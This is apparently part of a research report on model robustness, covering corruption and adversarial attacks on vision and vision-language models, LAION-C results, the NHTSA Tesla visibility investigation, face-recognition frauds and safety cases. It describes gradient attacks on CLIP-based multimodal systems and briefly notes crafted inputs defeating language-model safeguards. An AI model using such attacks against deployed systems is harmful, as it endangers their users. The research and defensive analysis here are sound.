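For a linear model, training with missing inputs is nearly the same as training with noise. Suppose the inputs have a mean of zero, and training hides half of them at random and doubles the rest, so that the expected score stays the same. With squared error, the average loss on an example is

(y − w·x)² + Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives

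(y − w·x)² + σ²·Σᵢ wᵢ²

If each input has a standard deviation of 0.25, then xᵢ² averages 0.25², and hiding half the inputs has the same average effect as noise with σ = 0.25. Both penalise the sum of the squared weights. Training against an L∞ attack with budget ε penalises the sum of their absolute sizes instead:

(|y − w·x| + ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ|)²

Masking should therefore help with noise more reliably than with attack.

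In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) tried a related idea in deep networks. Before training, they permanently removed randomly chosen units from the early layers, so the gaps were in the network rather than its input. A masked ResNet-18 was more accurate than an ordinary one at every level of Gaussian noise they tested. The table gives the masked network's results on CIFAR-10 under black-box PGD, with perturbations computed on another network.

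| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Random Mask | 90.1% | 90.3% |

The last column is weak evidence of robustness, because attacks built on one network may fail against a network with an unusual structure that is still easy to attack directly. Luo and colleagues also report some improvement under white-box attacks, and people struggled to recognise many of the images that fooled the masked network. Their main experiments did not include images with missing parts, so it is unclear whether masking parts of a network makes it more robust to missing input.

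### Conflicts between kinds of attack

Even robustness to one kind of attack may not extend to another. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 faint ones, an attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can reverse the faint features but not the strong one. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2, which limits the total size of all the changes, can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can hardly move the average of the faint ones.

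Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved nearly the same result for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

The conflict was much milder on real images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ attacks of size up to 4/255, L1 attacks, or both. The network trained only on L∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate under them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more effective attack for each image. Training on the stronger of the two attacks for each image raised the latter figure to 61.1%. Without any conflict, it could have been 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on L1 attacks alone.

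A network trained on both L∞ attacks and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose between them, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a weaker L∞ attack. Robustness to each attack on its own is therefore not enough if an attacker can combine them.

Training against every kind of attack also takes more computation, since each kind needs its own search. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this computation by sampling attack types during training instead of running all of them on each example.

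### Rankings that change in medical imaging

The best model under corruption may not be the best under attack. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) compared four small networks on seven sets of medical images, including blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Each network was trained five times on only 50 images per class. The corruptions were noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and cutout, which removes part of the image. The attacks used budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table shows each network's average rank over the seven data sets, where 1 is best.

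| Network | Clean | Corruption | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

ZACH-ViT, a transformer that does not encode the positions of image patches, ranked first on clean images, on corrupted images and under FGSM. ABMIL, which combines patches by a weighted average, ranked third under corruption but first under PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM. A hospital that chose a network by its performance on blurred and noisy scans would therefore not have chosen the one that did best under PGD.

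However, ABMIL's first place is not a reason to trust it. On blood cells, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was only 0.23 on clean images, compared with 0.60 for ZACH-ViT, so the score had less room to fall. On pneumonia X-rays, the two networks had similar AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81 on clean images, but PGD reduced these to 0.31 for ABMIL and 0.23 for ZACH-ViT, both worse than random guessing.

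## Has training on web-scale data made models robust?

Training on web-scale data has made models much more robust to corruption, but not to worst-case attack. On some badly distorted images, the best models now do better than people. Yet an attacker with full access to CLIP, a widely used web-trained model, can cut its average accuracy from 65% to 7% by changing each colour value by at most one brightness step.

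### What web-scale training involves

Most of the networks in earlier sections learned from between 50,000 and 1.3 million labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its own text close together. To classify a photograph x, a program compares its embedding f(x) with the embedding g(t_c) of a short sentence for each label c, such as "a photo of a dog":

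p_c = exp(s·cos(f(x), g(t_c))) / Σₖ exp(s·cos(f(x), g(tₖ)))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and s is a scale factor of about 100. Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat", with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. The probability of "dog" is then 99%, but it falls to 27% if a disturbance lowers the similarity for "dog" to 0.24. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

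Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without text or labels. Researchers usually classify images with it by training a linear classifier on its embeddings.

Models trained on web-scale data do far better on ImageNet-C than the networks of 2019. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 recent models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, whereas ResNet-50 scores 39%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, the successor to DINOv2, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the large models it compared. This progress raised the hope that enough varied data would make models robust in general, without special training for each disturbance.

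### Is ImageNet-C still a new test?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are meant to be unfamiliar, but people often upload blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures to the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts. They easily found similar pictures for all four groups of corruption.

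A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it has learned to handle unfamiliar images, or because its training data included similar images.

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to separate the two explanations, using six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which gave about 131,000 test images. Models and people sorted these into 16 broad classes, such as "boat" and "snake", so random guessing would score about 6%.

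Two further checks tested whether LAION-C's distortions were new. Models that scored almost equally well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C varied widely on LAION-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of image features, was about 70 between LAION-C and web images but only about 40 between ImageNet-C and web images. The first check is weak evidence, since hiding more of the object also makes a test harder. LAION-C's stickers cover an average of 66% of the object at the mildest setting and 92% at the strongest.

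### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person viewed 600 distorted images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had two seconds to choose a class. The table compares the people's accuracy with that of ResNet-50 and EVA-G, the model with the highest average.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
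|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 18.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4% | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
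| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 21.2% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA-G beat the best person by 12 points on average. Most of its lead came from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. EVA02-L came within half a point of the best person on glitched images and beat the best person on vertical lines, but people led it by over four points on mosaics. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best. Those two general-purpose models date from 2024, and their successors may do better.

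The scores are low partly by design, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. They then fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for a much higher score. Familiarity with a distortion also makes a large difference to accuracy, which is a good reason to doubt the scores on ImageNet-C.

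LAION-C is strong evidence that the best models have improved at handling more than the corruptions in their training data, but weaker evidence that they recognise objects better than people do. When stickers cover nine-tenths of a boat, a model can still answer "boat" from the water around it, and Li and colleagues think models use such background clues. EVA-G also learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, so pictures with covered parts were less new to it than intended. Its own training set held only about 30 million images, but web-scale data influenced it indirectly because it learned to reproduce features from CLIP.

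Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Observed agreement of 64% then gives κ = 0.25. Between models and people, κ never exceeded about 0.45. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images.

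How models compare with people depends on the test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) overlaid photographs with coloured geometric patterns and gave six people unlimited time to choose among ten classes. People scored over 93% at every pattern strength and beat all five models tested. At the highest strength, even the best of those models failed on about 13% of the images that people identified. The unlimited time probably helped the people, and the study did not run this test on the largest models.

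### Which ordinary edits still do harm?

Two studies from 2026 tested large models on common image edits. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models on nine edits, each over a range of strengths. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet for the most accurate model of each family.

| Edit | CLIP, zero-shot | DINOv2, linear classifier |
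|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Elastic stretching | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |

Blur and frost did the most harm, and contrast did the least. On photographs of food, CLIP lost 12.7 points to frost and 10.3 to defocus blur. DINOv2 lost less than CLIP on every edit in the table, but the comparison is uneven because only DINOv2's classifier was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

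Liu and colleagues call these models generally non-robust. That seems too harsh for accuracy, since the worst loss for DINOv2 here was 4.4 points. Their description rests mainly on how far the embeddings move. For each image, they found the smallest r for which some centre c satisfies

‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖₂ ≤ r for every strength k

where P(x, k) is the edited image. Every embedding has length 1, so r lies between 0, when the edit has no effect on the embedding, and 1. For JPEG compression, r averaged 0.084 for a CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size and design. For defocus blur the order reversed, at 0.108 and 0.146. Neither kind of training was better against every edit.

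Larger CLIP models generally had less stable embeddings than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model's embeddings were more stable than the smaller one's. A less stable model isn't necessarily less accurate, because an embedding can move further without changing the predicted label if the model separates the classes more widely. Within a model, though, accuracy on edited images fell almost linearly as their embeddings moved further.

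Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 complete vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The models have open weights and come from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The benchmark has 49 edits, of which 42 come at three strengths and seven are either on or off, making 133 settings. The models answered 869 MMBench questions, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 MMMU-Pro questions, which require more specialist knowledge and reasoning. The results below are averages over the nine models in the main comparison.

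| Edit to MMBench pictures | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Strong upsampling (enlarging by interpolation) | about 31 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 |
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 |

Strong upsampling lowered individual models' scores by up to 34 points, and strong elastic stretching was nearly as harmful. But depending on the model, 64% to 90% of mild edits lowered the MMBench score by at most one point. An average over all settings would hide the few that cause most of the failures.

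The damage people could see in a picture poorly predicted the loss. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest. Saxena and colleagues suggest that vision transformers are sensitive to edits like glass blur because they disturb the patterns inside each patch, whereas a change in brightness leaves those patterns in place. Liu and colleagues also found glass blur among the worst edits, which would fit this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

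Some of the drop in performance from flips and inverted colours may not be due to model errors. If a question asks which animal is on the left, flipping the picture horizontally changes the right answer, but the benchmark kept the original one. The same applies to questions about colour when the colours are inverted. Blur and upsampling do not have this problem.

Having more parameters did not reliably make models more robust. Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of settings, while a 4-billion-parameter InternVL model did so in 9.8%.

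### Does more data stop an attacker?

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern, pasted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Across the models, it roughly followed

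ASR = 55.5 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images)

with ASR in percent. The formula predicts 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. But models with more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors, ten times as much data lowered ASR by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. On that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would by itself be worth about 2 points.

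The separate estimates are rough because there are only 36 models, which also differ in design and data quality. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest ASR, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse, so careful selection may matter more than volume.

Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about worst-case attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues did not compute gradients or search for the change that would fool a particular model, so most of the study's "attacks" are corruptions as this report uses the term. They acknowledge the limitation and suggest gradient-based attacks as a next step.

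Models do much worse against gradient-based attacks. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), Dong, Zhang and colleagues attacked a CLIP model with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for small photographs. Its average accuracy over 15 data sets fell from 64.9% to 7.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.1% to 1.5%. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that self-supervised training without captions, like DINO's, improves robustness to corruption but protects classifiers against attack no better than ordinary supervised training.

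The earlier example with two measurements, one robust and one faint but highly predictive, suggests why. More photographs of cats and dogs would let a network estimate the best weights more precisely, but those weights would still favour the faint measurement. Web data includes plenty of foggy and blurred images, from which a network can learn to cope with fog and blur, but almost no perturbations computed against the network being trained.

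Adversarial fine-tuning helps much more. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet images, using broad classes such as "canine" as well as narrow ones such as "wolf". The resulting model scored 42.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 62.1% on clean images. Using a vision transformer with over three times as many parameters raised clean accuracy by six points but accuracy under attack by only 1.5. Robustness fell quickly as the allowed perturbation grew. A model trained and tested at 4/255 scored 38.8% on clean images and 14.7% under AutoAttack.

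### Attacks on models that see and write

Vision-language models often take their image encoder from CLIP, and with it CLIP's weakness to adversarial attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) swapped different encoders into LLaVA, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model. They attacked the images at ε = 8/255 with full access to the system, using several correct answers as targets to strengthen the attack.

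The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, each with 500 images. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions, and higher is better.

| Encoder and its training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: web-scale data, no attacks | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
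| FARE: CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16: attacked ImageNet images only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L: attacked web-scale images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training inside LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Scale alone does not protect against a worst-case attacker. The first and fourth encoders are the same size and were both trained on web-scale data, but only the one also trained on attacks kept a useful share of its performance. Scale does help when combined with adversarial training, as the scaling laws for CIFAR-10 would suggest, but the best system in the table still lost about half its caption score and two-fifths of its question-answering accuracy.

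Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text matters more than scale alone. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the ImageNet-only encoder is also smaller and was trained on far less data. AdvXL-G provides stronger support. This larger encoder had the same kind of web-scale adversarial training, then further training on attacked ImageNet images. It scored 34.4 on attacked captions, below the 41.6 of the smaller encoder without that last stage.

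The order of training also mattered. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strong attack was zero. The same training helped when it started from a robust encoder, but also updating the encoder lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1.

They also added random noise to each picture before an ordinary CLIP-based system processed it. This brought performance under attack close to that of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. But the defence failed against an attacker who knew everything about it, so it resembles the earlier defences that only made attacks harder to compute.

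### What happens when the text is disturbed?

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelling can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, much as glass blur disturbs the contents of an image patch. Testing is harder for text than for images because text has no equivalent of a pixel-change budget such as 8/255. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", which may reverse the right answer, so testers must check that each altered sentence keeps its meaning.

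Changing the text can reduce accuracy as much as changing the image. Dong and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CLIP with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to replace words with plausible alternatives, and average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 41.8%. Attacks that changed both the text and the image reduced it to about 31%.

Models can sometimes answer even when context is missing. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, the nine models answered about 41% of the MMBench questions correctly, compared with 88% with the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, they scored about 24% without pictures and 36% with them. For one small Qwen model, two severe edits to the MMMU-Pro pictures reduced accuracy more than removing the pictures did.

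Crafted inputs can also defeat the safeguards meant to stop language models from producing harmful content. Larger language models are not consistently better at resisting attacks, according to work by Nikolaus Howe and others cited by Zimmerli and colleagues. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders. Larger models gain more from computing power used for defence, so the advantage could eventually shift to defenders.

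## What harm has fragility done, and what do regulators ask for?

The best-documented harm from disturbed inputs involves glare and bad weather. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in use in glare, fog or airborne dust. Criminals have also made millions by beating face-recognition checks, but they used stolen photographs, fake video and wigs rather than computed perturbations. European law now lists adversarial examples among the threats that some AI systems must withstand, though it sets no minimum score.

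### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which sun glare does not affect and fog hardly weakens. According to NHTSA, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system with the change. This software is meant to recognise when camera images have become too poor and to warn the driver.

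NHTSA opened its investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged. One was the Arizona crash that killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

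In 2024 NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, and in 2026, more specifically, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Any camera can be dazzled, but a system that detects the problem can slow down or hand over control in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any alert came only just before impact, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres every second. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

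Tesla reported the Arizona crash to the agency on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the upgraded investigation, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla had said that a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means that the network reads raw sensor values before any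 image processing, it could recover detail that the processing used to discard, but not from a pixel that had already reached its maximum.

Other public statements fit poorly with the footnote. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, lists fifteen of them and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed this would have less reason to take over in fog, and the driver's supervision is the only safeguard left when the system gives no warning.

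The letter makes 24 requests in all. Several would help to settle the technical question:

- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, then to alert the driver, then to disengage;
- which conditions it cannot recognise at all;
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
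- everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

NHTSA considers that document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but it does not prove that radar would have prevented the crashes, and the letter does not reveal the document's contents.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer and could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if it did not. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes, the design of driver alerts and photon counting. It is unclear whether Tesla met the later deadline. As of early December 2026, the agency had announced no recall and had not closed the case.

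Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show whether FSD is more dangerous in glare than a human driver. That comparison would require the miles driven in poor visibility with and without FSD, and NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility. The evidence on warnings is stronger because it doesn't depend on a comparison; a system that is supposed to detect blinded cameras repeatedly failed to do so.

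### How thin the record is

The count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The cases behind the engineering analysis came from manufacturers' crash reports and the press, and NHTSA lists no complaints filed with its defects office. The agency is separately auditing how promptly Tesla files crash reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) cites numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they occurred.

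A crash can also enter the public record with no mention of software. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, matched the crash to Tesla's report to the regulator, which listed the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla had redacted parts of the data. Nobody has linked this crash to poor visibility, but it illustrates how much outsiders depend on the manufacturer to learn what a system was doing.

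MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes two frauds that got past face recognition. In China, two people bought photographs of strangers' faces, used an app to turn them into moving video, and fed the video to a tax office's face check in place of live footage from the phone's camera. Starting in 2018, they used the access to issue false invoices and collected about $77 million. In the United States, one man combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs to make fake driving licences, then passed an automated check that compared his face with the licence. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million.

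In the first fraud, the system failed to establish that the video came from a live camera. In the second, the check that the licence was real failed, but the face-matching model may have worked perfectly, since the face did match the photograph. Raising the model's score under AutoAttack from zero to 75% would not have made either fraud harder.

**Medicine.** Public evidence of a deliberate attack on a medical model in use is lacking. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) plausibly argues that because American doctors and insurers already adjust billing codes to increase or avoid payment, some might alter an image if an algorithm decided what to pay.

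Degraded images have caused a milder, well-documented problem. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics, where nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Staff then had to refer patients to a specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. This system detected degraded input, which Tesla's reportedly did not. Patients therefore faced delays and travel instead of wrong diagnoses, which is less harmful but still a burden.

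**Missing values and fraud detection.** Harm from a missing input is difficult to trace. Suppose a hospital's model replaces a missing blood test result with an average and gives a patient a low risk score. If the patient then gets worse, staff know that the score was wrong but have no reason to suspect the filled value. In fraud detection, banks have a reason not to publish how a thief got past their model, because the explanation would help other thieves. The absence of recorded cases in these fields is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

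### Would a real attacker compute a gradient?

Some researchers conclude that the field has studied the wrong threat. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including FGSM co-inventor Ian Goodfellow, looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep a change too small to notice, and found few convincing ones. Their best-known example is a stop sign, which an attacker who wants cars to miss it can knock over. Wind and collisions also knock signs over, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also point out that an attacker who can choose among ordinary inputs needs no perturbation. If a filter wrongly passes 1% of banned pictures, an attacker who submits a hundred can expect one to get through.

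In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which uses image recognition to spot copies of well-known websites. The attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping or altering a company's logo. This matches the two face-recognition frauds. More sophisticated attacks may still have gone unnoticed, since an attack that works well may leave nothing to investigate.

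The usual reply is that worst-case testing has uses besides stopping criminals. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to do it: to defend against an attacker, to find out how a model behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities. Searching for failures can reveal some that random testing would miss. Suppose a driving system fails at one combination of sun angle, road and traffic in 10,000. A thousand random simulations have about a 10% chance of including it. A search that keeps moving towards conditions where the system does worse may reach it much sooner, so engineers can fix the failure before anyone is hurt by it or exploits it.

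Attackers also change their methods when the easy ones stop working. Once a company blocks fake camera feeds and forged licences, the model itself becomes the next target. And when a million devices run the same software, one successful attack design is well worth the effort, as the umbrella that drew in commercial drones suggests.

Both sides are largely right because they answer different questions. The record supports Apruzzese and colleagues on what to defend first, so a company with a face check should test it with fake video before testing it against perturbations of ε = 8/255. The case for worst-case search is strongest when the search covers changes that really occur, such as sun angle, dirt and rotation, which a small L∞ budget mostly excludes. The failed attacks on commercial cars' sign recognition don't justify skipping such tests, because they used only three published methods.

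### What a safety case needs beyond a score

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but it doesn't show what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

**Stated operating conditions.** Engineers call the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself its operational design domain. "Daylight, dry roads, visibility above 100 metres" is an example. A limit like this is useful only if it follows from what the system can do. A car that detects an obstacle at distance D can avoid it by braking only if

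v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. Suppose fog cuts D to 50 metres and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the software brakes after half a second, the highest safe speed is about 52 miles per hour. If it relies on a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the limit is about 32. A supervised system therefore has to slow down more in fog than one that can be trusted to brake by itself, unless the driver sees the obstacle sooner. The distances and delays that the agency requested from Tesla are the numbers this calculation needs.

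**Detection of degraded input.** The system has to recognise when it has left those conditions, which is a separate classification problem with its own errors. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one minute in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A manufacturer can raise the alarm threshold or make the alert less intrusive, but either change increases the risk that a driver misses a real one. The agency has therefore asked Tesla to report its detector's true and false alarms, and any loss of detection that came with efforts to reduce false braking.

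A model's confidence is a poor substitute for such a detector, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers on disturbed images, as early FGSM results showed. A separate check on the sensor, such as the share of saturated pixels or the sharpness of a known edge on the car's bonnet, does not depend on the network's output.

Once a system detects a problem, it needs a safe fallback. Handing control to a person works only if that person is attentive and has time to act, and stopping works only where a stopped vehicle is not a hazard. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, which in effect removed an input for every car in the area. Waymo's self-driving taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote workers. Each car's fallback was reasonable on its own, but the company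 had not provided for thousands of requests at once, so a queue formed and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

**Redundant sensors.** If a camera and a lidar each fail on one trip in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail together on one trip in a million. But if heavy fog disables both on one trip in 10,000, joint failures are about 100 times as common. The second sensor should therefore have different weaknesses from the first. Radar, for example, is less affected by glare and fog. The software must also work when either sensor fails. Having two sensors does not guarantee this, as shown by the detectors that found almost nothing once lidar was removed.

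### How much can failure-free testing prove?

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains believable with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure thus show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million such trials. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

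In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

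A large fleet covers that distance quickly, but mileage alone doesn't show that its driving system is safe. In one of the posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million a day, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare. But most of those miles may have been driven by people, and the bound requires a reliable count of failures, which Tesla told the agency it could not consistently produce for these crashes. Encountering many situations also doesn't show that the system handled each one correctly.

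The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a system drives 300 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are in low sun, the overall bound is one death per 100 million miles, but the bound for low sun is one per million, a hundred times weaker.

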